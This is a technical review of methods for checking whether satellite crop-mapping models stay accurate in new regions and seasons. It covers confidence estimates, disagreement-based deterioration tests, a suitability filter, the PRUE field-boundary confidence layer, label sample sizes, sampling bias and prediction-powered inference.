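With well-timed images, the accuracy estimate was close at three of the four sites, so the model's confidence can sometimes indicate its accuracy in a new country. But at Giurgiu, the only one of the four where the model mislabelled most of the land, the estimate was 0.59 when the actual accuracy was 0.43.

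Eight sites are too few to estimate the size of the error precisely. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average overestimate would be about 0.07 to 0.33. But the sample isn't random, because half the sites are in the United States and Kolluru and colleagues could use only places with suitable images from both periods. The overestimate at Thizy-les-Bourgs is so small that rounding in the published figures could account for it. The experiment also covers only one cause of failure, bad timing. ATC and weighting by confidence might do better, but both require the confidence of every pixel, and the published figures are averages.

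### Deterioration tests based on disagreement

An operator may not need to know the model's exact accuracy if a test can show that it has become worse. Several such tests train a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on data from the training region and disagree with it as much as possible on data from the new region. If the critic can disagree often in the new region without making mistakes on the training data, the training labels provide little support for the deployed model's predictions there.

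The same idea can give an upper limit on the loss of accuracy. The measure is

disagreement discrepancy = disagreement in the deployment region − disagreement in the training region

If the critic were the true labelling, its disagreement with the deployed model would equal the model's error, and the discrepancy would equal the increase in error from the training region to the deployment region. The largest discrepancy that any critic can reach is therefore an upper limit on that increase, as long as the true labelling is among the critics considered. This argument fails under concept shift, where the same curve corresponds to one crop in the training region and another in the deployment region, because a single critic must give that curve the same label in both.

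The largest discrepancy is hard to find because a count of disagreements changes in jumps, so developers replace the count with a smooth loss function that standard training methods can minimise. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that two widely used loss functions can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. A critic that disagrees too little makes the upper limit too low and can cause a test to miss a collapse. Their replacement loss gave a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of their experiments and made a test for harmful shifts more sensitive. Their proofs assume covariate shift.

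D3M, the monitor that Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids training a new critic for each batch of data:

1. The developers train the model with a last layer that returns a probability distribution over the class scores instead of a single set of scores.
2. They draw a batch of unlabelled images from held-back training-region data and sample many alternative sets of predictions for it. For each set, they compute the share of predictions that differ from the model's usual ones, and they keep the largest share.
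3. They repeat this for many batches, which shows how much disagreement is normal.
4. In deployment, they do the same with a new batch and raise an alarm if its disagreement exceeds, for example, 90% of the normal values.

The team tested D3M on three shifts known to lower accuracy: heart-disease records from other hospitals, tissue images from other hospitals, and a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with 10 or 50 unlabelled examples, at an intended false-alarm rate of 10%. Detectron is an earlier test that trains critics.

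| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | Photographs, 10 | Photographs, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier separating old from new inputs | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11% | 66% | 5% | 4% | 16% | 89% |
| Deep ensemble | 13% | 64% | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

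The main advantage of using disagreement is that it can detect a drop in accuracy even when the inputs have barely changed. In the photograph tests, the new images closely resemble the old ones, so methods that compare only inputs almost never raised an alarm, although the model had become less accurate. Detectron and D3M, which use disagreement, detected the drop in about three quarters or more of the tests with 50 images.

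D3M's results were unstable, however. On the heart data, its detection rate was 38% with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50. With 50 patients, the standard deviation across repeated runs was 33 percentage points. Users also have to choose a temperature for the sampled predictions, and a bad choice can make the monitor raise an alarm on every batch.

Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to check for false alarms. A model trained on patients from before 2018 remained about as accurate in later years, and D3M seldom raised an alarm. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included progressively more older patients, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

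None of these tests used satellite images, and D3M may share the weakness of confidence scores. It draws its alternative predictions at random from the model's probabilities, and Nguyen and colleagues report that the sampled last layers mostly agree with the usual prediction. If they agreed completely and the temperature were 1, the average disagreement would be 1 minus mean confidence. At Giurgiu, that disagreement would have risen only from 38.4% to 39.0%, while accuracy fell by 24 points. Training a critic on the new images might reveal more disagreement, but it would require the training data and more computing power.

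### The suitability filter

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that approves a model for new data only when there is evidence that its accuracy has not fallen too far. Otherwise, it returns "inconclusive". The test therefore withholds approval by default, whereas a shift detector treats a new region as safe until it finds a difference.

The filter computes 12 signals from each of the model's predictions, such as confidence, entropy and the gap between the two highest class scores. A logistic regression, trained on separate labelled data from the original setting, turns these signals into a probability that the prediction is correct. The filter averages these probabilities to estimate the model's accuracy.

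The filter then computes this average for a labelled test set and for the user's unlabelled data. The user chooses a margin m, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that

estimated accuracy on the user's data < estimated accuracy on the test data − m

and approves the model only if the data make this unlikely. For example, if the estimates are 80% and 78% and the margin is 5 points, the model passes if there are enough samples to rule out a loss of more than 5 points. With few samples, the result is inconclusive.

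The test limits false approvals only if the estimated accuracies are right or the user knows how far off they are. Pouget and colleagues suggest measuring the errors in these estimates on a small labelled sample from the user and adjusting the margin accordingly. They did not make this adjustment in their main experiments.

The filter was tested on FMoW-WILDS with a margin of zero, so approving the model was correct only if its accuracy had not fallen at all. On shifted data, 91.9% of the filter's decisions were correct, and it wrongly approved the model in 1.8% of the cases where accuracy had fallen. It made no false approvals in the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points.

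Accuracy fell in nearly three quarters of the experiments on shifted data, so a filter that never approved anything would have been right in almost 75% of them. Judging from the reported rates, the filter approved about three quarters of the cases it should have approved. The nearly 29,000 experiments reused the same 46 groups of images with different test sets and three versions of the model, so they provide much less evidence than that many independent experiments would.

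The shifted data are images from later years, 2013 to 2017, with some groups also divided by world region. The appendix does not describe any region as held out of training. The validation images from the earlier years include 446 from outside Asia, Europe and the Americas, so the training images probably cover Africa and Oceania too. The 91.9% result therefore measures how the filter handles later images rather than images from a new region.

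One group, the African images from 2016 and 2017, is closer to the case of a region with few labels. The model's accuracy on these images was only 33.5%, compared with about 60% on images from the earlier years. Because the filter never approved a model that had lost more than 3 points, it must have returned "inconclusive" here every time. The user could not have known from that result whether accuracy had fallen by 3 points or by 27.

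The choice of signals matters more than their number. The energy score alone, which summarises the size of all the class scores, also gave 91.9% correct decisions. The standard deviation of the class scores gave 72.3% on data like the training data but only 28.3% on the shifted data. On the shifted data, decisions based on it wrongly approved the model in 81% of the cases where accuracy had fallen. An operator without labels from the new region would not have seen this failure.

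Pouget and colleagues found that the filter often overestimated accuracy on shifted data, especially when accuracy had fallen further. Its decisions were usually still correct because the estimate also fell, though by less than the true accuracy. The direction of the change is enough when the margin is zero, but a larger margin also requires estimating its size. In a separate experiment with a margin of 5 points, they found that miscalibration on the new data increased false approvals.

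Prithvi's out-of-season results show how large this effect could be. Suppose a simple filter uses mean confidence as its estimate of accuracy and compares each site's out-of-season images with its in-season ones. With a margin of zero, it would approve none of the eight sites, because confidence fell at all of them. With a margin of 10 points and millions of pixels per scene, it would approve six, five of them wrongly, including Kearney, where accuracy fell by 48 points. The 12 signals in the full filter might reduce these mistakes, but Pouget and colleagues did not test that filter on crop maps. A margin of zero would avoid the mistakes, but the filter would then also withhold approval from sites where accuracy had fallen by only one point.

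## Reliability maps learned from labelled countries

The suitability filter uses a small model to predict whether each of a classifier's answers is correct. A reliability map applies the same idea to places. Its developers train a second model where labels exist, then use it to score the main model's output elsewhere. A global map of field boundaries released in 2026 comes with one such monitor.

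PRUE, the field-outlining model by Muhawenayo and colleagues, produced the global map from Sentinel-2 images. The map contains 3.17 billion field outlines in 241 countries and territories, about half for 2024 and half for 2025. The reliability map, called the confidence layer, divides the world into cells of about 500 by 500 metres and scores each one. Taylor Geospatial, the research organisation that publishes both maps, says the layer lets users judge where to trust the predictions and filter the outlines accordingly.

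### How the confidence layer works

PRUE gives each 10-metre pixel a probability of being background, field interior or field boundary. For each cell of about 2,500 pixels, the developers count the pixels that PRUE labels as interior and as boundary, and compute the average entropy of each group. From these four numbers they derive three more: the ratio of interior to boundary pixels, the share of the cell that is field, and the ratio of the two entropies.

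A random forest of 200 decision trees turns the seven features into a score. Its training data came from the 24 countries in Fields of The World, the benchmark by Kerner and colleagues. The developers prepared the data in these steps:

1. They grouped nearby labelled fields and drew a line around each group, to mark the areas where labels exist.
2. Within these areas, they kept the cells where PRUE had predicted at least one field pixel.
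3. They marked a cell as "field" if any labelled field touched it and as "non-field" otherwise.
4. They removed doubtful non-field cells.
5. They sampled up to 5,000 cells of each kind per country.

These labels limit what we can infer from the score. A cell covers 25 hectares, and one real field at its corner makes it a field cell, even if PRUE drew everything else in the cell wrongly. The training data also contains no cells where PRUE found nothing, so the score can be used to detect false fields but not missed ones.

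Portugal's labels cover 5,040 fields in the Azores, and the 2025 map detected none of their area. The map's developers left Portugal out of the country-by-country recall figures, and Portugal had too few usable cells to test the confidence layer. They report a mean recall of 0.85, meaning the map found 85% of the labelled field area in an average country. If that mean covers the other 23 countries, counting Portugal as zero would lower it to 0.81.

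### The choice of negative examples

A cell without labelled fields may still contain real ones, because the benchmark outlines only some of the fields in countries such as Brazil, India, Kenya and Rwanda. The developers therefore kept a non-field cell only if, on average across its pixels, at most two of eight global cropland maps showed cropland. This left 58,521 of 553,313 non-field cells.

The table shows how the rule affected the forest's AUROC for telling field cells from non-field cells. The last column gives the AUROC when features from the cropland maps are added.

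| Cropland maps allowed to show cropland in a non-field cell | AUROC with PRUE's features | AUROC with cropland maps added |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| At most 3 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| At most 2 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| At most 1 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The developers attribute the low AUROC without a filter to real fields among the supposed non-field cells. If those hidden fields score like other fields, they would have to make up about three quarters of the supposed non-field cells to lower the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.58, which is possible where labels are sparse. But the filter also removes true non-field cells that several maps mistake for cropland, and these may be the hardest errors to detect. The 0.82 therefore measures how well the forest separates fields from land that most cropland maps agree is not cropland. Its AUROC over all of PRUE's false fields could be lower.

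The rise to 0.96 is partly circular. The developers selected only non-field cells with a cropland count of two or less, so any cell with a higher count must be a field cell. A rule based on the count alone could score well without detecting any of PRUE's mistakes. The developers left the cropland features out of the released layer for this reason, but the cropland maps still determined which non-field cells the forest learned from.

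Cropland maps can miss a lot of cropland where farms are small. *Mapping 17 million fields in Mozambique* (Rufin, 2026) presents a national map made from 1.5-metre images and estimates that the country has 76,300 square kilometres of active cropland. GLAD, one of the eight maps in the count, shows 40,900. Different years and definitions may explain part of the gap. Rufin's map is only moderately accurate for cropland, but the area estimate corrects for known errors. If the cropland maps also miss small fields in Kenya or Rwanda, some real fields entered the training data as non-field cells, which would train the forest to give such fields low scores.

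An independent cropland map could still help an operator spot false fields. Measuring how much it helps would require negative examples chosen in some other way, such as by people inspecting images.

### Leaving out one country at a time

The developers imitated deployment in a new country by training the forest on all but one country and testing it on the one left out. The AUROC averaged 0.84, ranging from 0.64 in Brazil to 0.95 in Slovakia. Brazil is the benchmark's only South American country, so its score is closer to what an operator might see on an unlabelled continent. When Slovakia was left out, the forest could still learn from nearby Croatia and Slovenia. Brazil's incomplete labels may also have lowered its score.

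The test was easier than a real deployment because PRUE had already trained on labels from many of these countries. In an unlabelled country, neither PRUE nor the forest would have trained on local labels. PRUE might then draw false fields with low entropy, much as Prithvi mislabelled crops with high confidence at Kearney, and the forest could mistake them for real ones.

Surprisingly, the average for left-out countries is slightly higher than the 0.82 from ordinary cross-validation. This is probably because ordinary cross-validation pools the countries, so it also compares field cells in one country with non-field cells in another. The invented scores below show the difference.

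| Country | Score of a field cell | Score of a non-field cell |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The AUROC is 1 within each country but 0.75 across both, because country B's field cell scores lower than country A's non-field cell. A threshold of 0.4 would keep both cells in country A and remove both in country B. A high AUROC within each country therefore does not justify using one threshold worldwide.

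### The 0.4 threshold

The recommended filter keeps outlines in cells that score at least 0.4. For 2025, this retains 844 million of 1.55 billion outlines, or 54%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 leaves 23%, so a small change in the threshold greatly changes the size of the filtered map.

Raw scores reach only about 0.58. Taylor Geospatial's *FTW Global*, the page for the downloadable outlines, explains that the published data rescale them:

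displayed confidence = raw score / 0.578 × 100

The threshold of 0.4 becomes 69 and the highest raw score becomes 100. A score of 100 means only that no cell scored higher, but a user could easily read it as certainty.

Some outlines have no score because the layer's coverage is complete mainly in the 24 labelled countries. Taylor Geospatial warns that a missing value is not a low score. But in most databases, a filter for values of at least 69 also drops records with no value, so a user may remove these outlines without noticing.

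In the Arsi highlands of Ethiopia, the filter removed every outline, although the predictions looked like real fields. Taylor Geospatial advises against the default threshold in smallholder regions that look different from the training data, and recommends using the unfiltered predictions with the continuous score. To follow this advice, users must already know that their region differs from the training data. They can't infer this from low scores, because false fields get low scores too.

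### Filtering in Finland

The developers compared the 2024 map with complete national farm registers in three of the labelled countries. In the table, precision is the share of predicted field pixels that are correct, and recall is the share of real field pixels that the map includes.

| Country | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Latvia | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
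| Finland | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.740 |
| Finland, filtered at 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.745 |

The comparison counted only seasonal crops as fields, as in PRUE's training data, so a predicted field on permanent grassland counted as an error.

In Finland, PRUE's F1 fell from 0.83 in the southern farming belt to below 0.13 in Lapland, where the model marked forest clearings, bogs and wet meadows as fields. The confidence scores were also lower in the north, so a user who checked the confidence layer would have had some warning about Lapland. The developers count this as a success.

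The filter itself achieved much less. Lapland has little cropland, so even perfect filtering there might not raise the national F1 much. But the precision and recall figures imply that, across Finland, the filter removed only about a quarter of the false field pixels, along with 8% of the correct ones, even though Finnish labels had helped to train the forest.

### Fragmented fields in Zambia

No public register of field boundaries exists for Zambia, so the developers compared their 2025 map with another model's 2024 map, which is not ground truth either. The other model was a variant of PRUE trained on African labels and applied to sharper images.

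| | Other map | Global map, all outlines | Global map, filtered at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outlines | 7.7 million | 39.4 million | 6.9 million |
| Median area | 0.31 ha | 0.06 ha | 0.07 ha |
| Total area | 9.2 million ha | – | 1.9 million ha |

After filtering, the two maps have nearly the same number of outlines, but the global map covers only about a fifth as much land, and its median outline is seven pixels in size. The developers conclude that PRUE split individual fields into clusters of tiny pieces. Even after the filter removed more than four fifths of the outlines, most of the rest were fragments.

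The confidence layer was not trained to detect when PRUE splits fields into too many pieces. For example, a fully farmed cell could contain 80 fields of 0.31 hectares, which PRUE might split into 400 pieces of 0.06 hectares. The cell would count as a field cell in training whether PRUE drew 80 outlines or 400. The number of boundary pixels might reveal the fragmentation, but because the label is the same in both cases, the forest is not trained to lower the score for it.

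Pixel IoU can hide fragmented fields, just as it hid merged fields in Cambodia. *Fields of the Planet* (Corley, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) shows a fragmented prediction with an IoU of 72% but an F1 score for whole fields of only 27%. Instead of IoU, a reliability map could predict the share of real fields in a cell that match a predicted outline. Developers could train it in countries with complete labels.

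In many smallholder regions, such a monitor would probably have to reject most outlines. Corley and colleagues drew true field outlines on a 10-metre grid and converted the result back into outlines. Only 7.5% of fields below 0.5 hectares remained separate, compared with 88.3% on a 3-metre grid. Most of the others merged with their neighbours before any model had made a prediction. Rufin found that 78% of fields in Mozambique are smaller than 0.5 hectares.

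### Which countries have labels

The random forest must itself work in places where it has no labels. Its average AUROC for left-out countries predicts its performance in a new country only if that country resembles the labelled ones. Of the 24 labelled countries, 17 are in Europe, and none are in North America, Central Asia, Australia or the Middle East. An average of 0.84 could, for example, combine 0.88 in Europe with about 0.76 elsewhere, and the second figure would be more relevant to an operator in Zambia.

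Countries with public farm registers also tend to have larger fields, which are easier for PRUE to map, so label availability is related to the accuracy that the monitor is supposed to predict. Adding more registers would not necessarily fix this. *Delineate Anything v2* (Lavreniuk, Kussul and colleagues, 2026) uses 73 million labelled fields from 61 countries and acknowledges that their distribution reflects the availability of open land records, not deliberate sampling.

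Lavreniuk and colleagues hand-labelled a test set of four images from each of 100 countries. Researchers could use a test set like this to check a reliability map in many countries that have no register. However, four images would reveal only a severe failure in any one country, and the set does not represent the world's fields because it gives a small country as much weight as India.

Another approach is to collect labels where the model does badly. A dataset from the World Resources Institute and Arizona State University includes 909 samples from 17 South American ecoregions, chosen for poor model performance and for farming practices particular to the continent. Training a reliability map on such samples could help it predict failures that are missing from European registers. But a test on places chosen for poor performance would understate a model's average accuracy across the continent.

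Taylor Geospatial's *global data* now calls the map with the confidence layer the first edition. Taylor Geospatial recommends the second edition for current work. That edition includes yearly maps of field and boundary probabilities, which operators with some local labels could use to train a reliability map for their own region.

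## Checking with a small labelled sample

With a few labels from the deployment region, an operator can measure a model's accuracy directly, without the assumptions that label-free estimators need. About 20 labels can expose a severe collapse if the operator picks the fields at random. Most field labels come from places that are easy to reach, though, and collecting more labels from those places doesn't remove the bias.

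### How many labels reveal a collapse

Suppose a model has a claimed accuracy a₀ of 0.85 but a true accuracy a₁ in the deployment region. The operator checks n random fields and raises an alarm if the share of correct predictions is too far from 0.85 to be chance. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for n. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power), it becomes

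n = ((1.96 √(a₀(1 − a₀)) + 0.84 √(a₁(1 − a₁))) / (a₀ − a₁))²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. For a true accuracy of 0.60, the fraction is (0.70 + 0.41) / 0.25 = 4.45, and its square is 19.8, so the operator needs 20 labels. The last column of the table adds 1/(a₀ − a₁) to correct for errors coming in whole numbers.

| True accuracy | Labels needed | Labels needed with correction |
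|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.70 | 53 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 114 | 124 |
| 0.80 | 430 | 450 |

Detecting a 5-point fall takes about 21 times as many labels as detecting a 25-point fall, because the required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the fall.

The figure of 20 is slightly too low. NIST advises using the normal approximation only if the claimed error rate would produce at least five errors, and with 20 labels it would produce three. An exact calculation is easy for such small samples. With 20 labels and an alarm at seven or more errors, the false-alarm rate is 2% and the chance of detection is 75%. With 24 labels and an alarm at eight or more, the false-alarm rate is still 2% and the chance of detection rises to 81%.

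The size of the region hardly affects how many labels are needed, so 24 random fields work as well for a country as for a district. But a national sample only tests the model's average performance across the country. An operator who wants a separate check in each of 200 districts needs 24 labels in each, or 4,800 in total. Checking a rare crop also takes more labels, because if 6% of fields grow wheat, 24 random fields will typically include only one or two of them.

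Estimating accuracy takes more labels than detecting a collapse. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points requires up to 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2 labels, which rounds up to 385. Mughees and colleagues checked their map in Maine with 385 points. That was enough to distinguish it from the Cropland Data Layer, but not from another model that scored 1.8 points lower.

### Labels from the same field

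The formula assumes that each label adds independent information, but pixels from the same field do not. In the soybean parcel near Ferrara, for example, the European Union's map had the same error on all 1,245 pixels.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of labels in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels they are worth. With ten pixels per field and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, so 200 pixels from 20 fields are worth only 24 independent labels.

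The correlation has to be measured between the errors themselves. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which paired scores have zero correlation, but whether they fall below the 90th percentile is correlated at 0.44 within pairs. This raises the variance of the number of scores below that percentile by 44%. Uncorrelated confidence scores would therefore not prove that a model's errors are independent.

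A labelled sample is more informative when it is spread across many places. *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation* (2020) planned a household survey and found that using as many clusters as possible was the most efficient choice. About 30 clusters of 15 households, 450 in all, gave roughly as much information as 260 independent households. An operator with a fixed budget should likewise visit many places and label few fields in each, as far as travel costs allow.

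### Drawing the sample and labelling it

*From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, recommends a probability sample, in which every place on the map has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal, so an operator can sample a larger share of the fields mapped as rare crops, then weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection to restore the correct proportions.

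Labelling errors can cause false alarms. Sialelli and colleagues report that people who interpret the same satellite images can disagree on 30% or more of places. Suppose a two-class map is 85% accurate, 10% of the reference labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. The measured accuracy is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78, so a large sample would show a 7-point fall in accuracy that never happened. Sialelli and colleagues recommend using several interpreters who do not know what the map shows at each place.

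Crop types are harder to check than cropland because interpreters often cannot recognise the crop in an image. To check its 2021 cropland map, WorldCereal drew 50,000 random sites and had several experts interpret each one. It checked its crop-type maps against whatever street-level photographs were available and reported the results as agreement instead of accuracy. Checking crop types at random sites therefore usually requires visiting the fields during the growing season.

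### Labels from convenient places

Field teams often label what they can see from the road and skip small or remote parcels. Zaytar and colleagues measured how much this distorts test scores in their five European regions with full farm registers: Vaucluse, Hérault and Bouches-du-Rhône in France, Goriška in Slovenia and Osnabrück in Germany.

The study turned six documented collection habits into rules that make some parcels more likely to enter the sample. Each run drew 1,000 labelled parcels under one rule and trained a classifier to separate the region's most common crop (vines in four of the regions) from all others. The study then compared the usual test score, from cross-validation that assigns the labels to five test groups at random, with the model's true score on 5,000 random parcels.

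The table shows how far the test score exceeded the true macro-F1, averaged over 16 runs.

| Parcels the rule favours | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Near roads | −0.020 (Hérault) | +0.007 (Osnabrück) |
| Near settlements | −0.009 (Hérault) | +0.012 (Osnabrück) |
| At low elevations | +0.008 (Osnabrück) | +0.115 (Vaucluse) |
| On gentle slopes | +0.022 (Osnabrück) | +0.112 (Goriška) |
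| In one pilot area | +0.011 (Osnabrück) | +0.171 (Vaucluse) |
| Large parcels | +0.031 (Osnabrück) | +0.198 (Goriška) |

A biased sample distorts the score only if the model performs differently on the parcels the sample leaves out. Sampling near roads caused almost no distortion in these regions, probably because roadside parcels were about as easy to classify as the rest. Favouring large parcels caused the most distortion in three regions.

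Zaytar and colleagues chose regions where they expected large gaps, and for each rule, the table shows results at the strength that produced the largest average gap. The results therefore show how large the problem can get, and the gap may be smaller in a typical campaign. But the simulations applied these habits one at a time, and real campaigns often combine several.

### Spatial cross-validation

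A common remedy is spatial block cross-validation, which divides the map into squares and puts all the labels in a square in the same fold, to keep the model from training on close neighbours of the test fields. In a new set of runs for Goriška, the rule that favoured large parcels inflated the random cross-validation score by 0.192. With 5-kilometre blocks, the score was still 0.181 too high, because the test parcels were still mostly large.

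Researchers disagree about when blocks help. In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) simulated maps of forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin. With randomly placed training points, random cross-validation estimated the error well, while cross-validation with blocks overestimated it because the blocks made the test harder than the real task. With clustered points, random cross-validation underestimated the error.

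Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing the split to match the prediction task. For example, k-nearest-neighbour distance matching (kNNDM) groups the labels so that the distances from test points to training points resemble the distances from the mapped area to the labels. This gave reliable estimates of model performance except when the model had to predict for an entirely new region. In that case, every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, although the estimates were closer to actual performance within the area of applicability. They conclude that only a probability sample from the mapped area gives an unbiased estimate.

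### Combining labels with the model's own outputs

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds information from unlabelled fields to a small set of labels. For overall accuracy, a simple version is

estimate = mean confidence on unlabelled fields + average over labelled fields of (correctness − confidence)

where correctness is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The first part estimates accuracy from the model's outputs alone, and the second corrects it with the errors on local labels. Suppose the model's mean confidence is 0.61 across a region. On 100 random labelled fields, its accuracy is 0.20 and its mean confidence 0.62. The estimate is 0.61 + (0.20 − 0.62) = 0.19.

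If the labelled fields are a random sample, their mean confidence equals the region's on average. The two confidence terms then cancel on average, so the estimate is right on average however badly calibrated the model is. The difference of confidences, a label-free estimator, has a similar formula but calculates its correction from data in the training region, where the model may be much less overconfident.

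How much confidence scores improve on labels alone depends on how well they separate right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose half the fields have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, while the others have a confidence of 0.5 and are right 40% of the time. The variance of correctness is 0.24, but the variance of correctness minus confidence is 0.20. With plenty of unlabelled fields, 20 labels combined with confidence scores then give an estimate about as precise as 24 labels alone. If confidence had no relation to correctness, including it would make the estimate noisier.

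### Weights for a biased sample

When the labels are not a random sample, the correction needs weights. Zaytar and colleagues train a second classifier, the propensity model, to tell labelled fields from unlabelled ones. It gives each labelled field a probability q of belonging to the labelled sample, and the field's weight is

w = (1 − q) / q

This estimates, up to a constant factor, the importance-weighting density ratio between the deployment region and the labelled sample. The table shows an invented example in which small fields make up half of the region but only a tenth of the labels.

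| | Large fields | Small fields |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 90 | 10 |
| Labelled and correctly predicted | 81 | 5 |
| Unlabelled | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Probability q | 90/2,590 | 10/2,510 |
| Weight | 27.8 | 250 |
| Mean confidence | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Without weights, accuracy appears to be 86%. Both groups of labels have the same total weight, 2,500, so the correction is the plain average of their differences between accuracy and mean confidence, 0.90 − 0.92 and 0.50 − 0.78, or −0.15. Adding this to the mean confidence on unlabelled fields, 0.85, gives a weighted estimate of 70%. Importance weighting without the confidence terms also gives 70% here, as the average of 90% and 50%.

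The effective sample size shows how many labels the result really depends on:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example, the effective sample size is 36, although there are 100 labels. Most of the reduction comes from the ten small fields, which carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size measures only how evenly the weights are spread, so equal weights would raise it to 100 but give the wrong performance estimate.

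To estimate macro-F1, Zaytar and colleagues apply the same correction to the frequencies of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and put the results into the F1 formula. Before the correction, a field that the model labels as vines with 0.84 confidence counts as 0.84 of a true positive and 0.16 of a false positive. Because they also train the crop classifier on their labels, they score each labelled field with a model that was not trained on it. This step is unnecessary for a model trained in another region.

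The weights remove the bias only if labelled and unlabelled fields with similar features have similar errors. If field teams label only the small fields that look healthy from the road, and the features do not record crop health, the estimate will still be too high. Importance weighting also requires some labelled fields of every kind.

### Results in the five regions

The next table compares average errors over 32 new runs, under the rule that caused the largest gap in each region. The weights came from a propensity model that used AlphaEarth embeddings.

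| Method | Vaucluse | Goriška | Bouches-du-Rhône | Hérault | Osnabrück |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | +0.170 | +0.192 | +0.111 | +0.119 | +0.026 |
| Block cross-validation | +0.166 | +0.181 | +0.031 | +0.115 | +0.010 |
| kNNDM by map distance | +0.158 | +0.186 | −0.035 | +0.118 | +0.024 |
| Importance weighting | +0.067 | +0.058 | −0.032 | +0.010 | +0.004 |
| Weighted PPI | +0.065 | +0.065 | +0.048 | +0.002 | +0.001 |

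PPI reduced the largest error to 0.07, and importance weighting with the same weights did almost as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from the weights, and the model's outputs on unlabelled parcels added little.

These averages make both methods look more accurate than they are in a single run, because positive and negative errors from different runs cancel out. An operator has only one set of labels, so their errors don't cancel this way. Across all rules and regions, the typical size of the error in a single run was 0.057 with random cross-validation, 0.040 with PPI and 0.043 with importance weighting. In Osnabrück, where there was little bias to remove, PPI increased the typical error from 0.027 to 0.037.

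Knowing more about how the team chose its fields did not always help. Zaytar and colleagues also tried a propensity model based on the variable used in the selection rule, such as parcel size. It separated labelled from unlabelled parcels better than the embeddings did, but it concentrated its weights on fewer labels. Under the worst rules, the effective sample size was 10 to 34 out of 1,000, compared with 48 to 95 for embeddings. Across all rules and regions, its typical single-run error was 0.061, slightly worse than with random cross-validation. Even the true selection probabilities gave a typical error of 0.043.

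The confidence intervals were too narrow as well. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so in 89% of all runs and 85% of runs under the worst rules. A second kind of interval, built by resampling whole blocks of labels, contained the true score in only 80% of runs under the worst rules.

### A roadside dataset in Kenya

Zaytar and colleagues then applied the method to three Kenyan datasets. The largest change was for Helmets, whose labels come from helmet cameras worn by people travelling along roads. Random cross-validation gave a macro-F1 of 0.93 for separating crops from other land. Block cross-validation gave 0.76, and PPI gave 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.82.

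Collecting labels near roads did little harm in Europe, so nearness to roads alone may not explain this fall. Each Helmets photograph provides one crop label in the field and one non-crop label at the camera's position on the road, about 20 metres away. A classifier can score well on these labels by separating fields from roads, but most non-crop land in the region is not road, and trees alone cover 44% of it.

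The estimate of 0.61 is very uncertain because the 2,478 labels have an effective sample size of 20, and eight of them carry half of the total weight. Weighting made the mix of land cover more realistic overall, but grassland, which covers 20% of the region, received only 0.8% of the weight. No region-wide labels exist to check the result. The fall is more credible than its size, because the estimate dropped in all 30 repeated runs and the whole interval lies below 0.93.

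For the other two datasets, from WorldCereal and the farm-advice project PlantVillage, PPI raised the score by 0.02 and 0.07. The intervals for both changes included zero, so these results neither confirm the original scores nor show that they were wrong.

Weighted labels with an effective sample size of 20 are not equivalent to the 20 random labels that can reveal a collapse, because they represent the region only if the propensity model is right. Random labels represent it by design, so for an operator in Kenya, visiting a few dozen random places might be more useful than collecting thousands more roadside photographs.

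### Monitoring over time

A single check can become out of date when the season or sensor changes, but repeating an ordinary test makes false alarms more likely. If an operator ran an independent test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines PPI with limits that remain valid however often the operator looks. At each time step, the monitor receives a few labelled inputs and a larger number of unlabelled ones. An auxiliary model supplies provisional labels, and the true labels correct the resulting error estimate:

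estimate = η × average provisional loss on unlabelled inputs + average over labelled inputs of (true loss − η × provisional loss)

The loss can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The number η controls how much the estimate relies on the auxiliary model, and the monitor can adjust it using earlier data. The monitor averages the estimates made since deployment began and computes a lower limit for the true average loss. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit for the model's normal loss plus a margin chosen by the operator.

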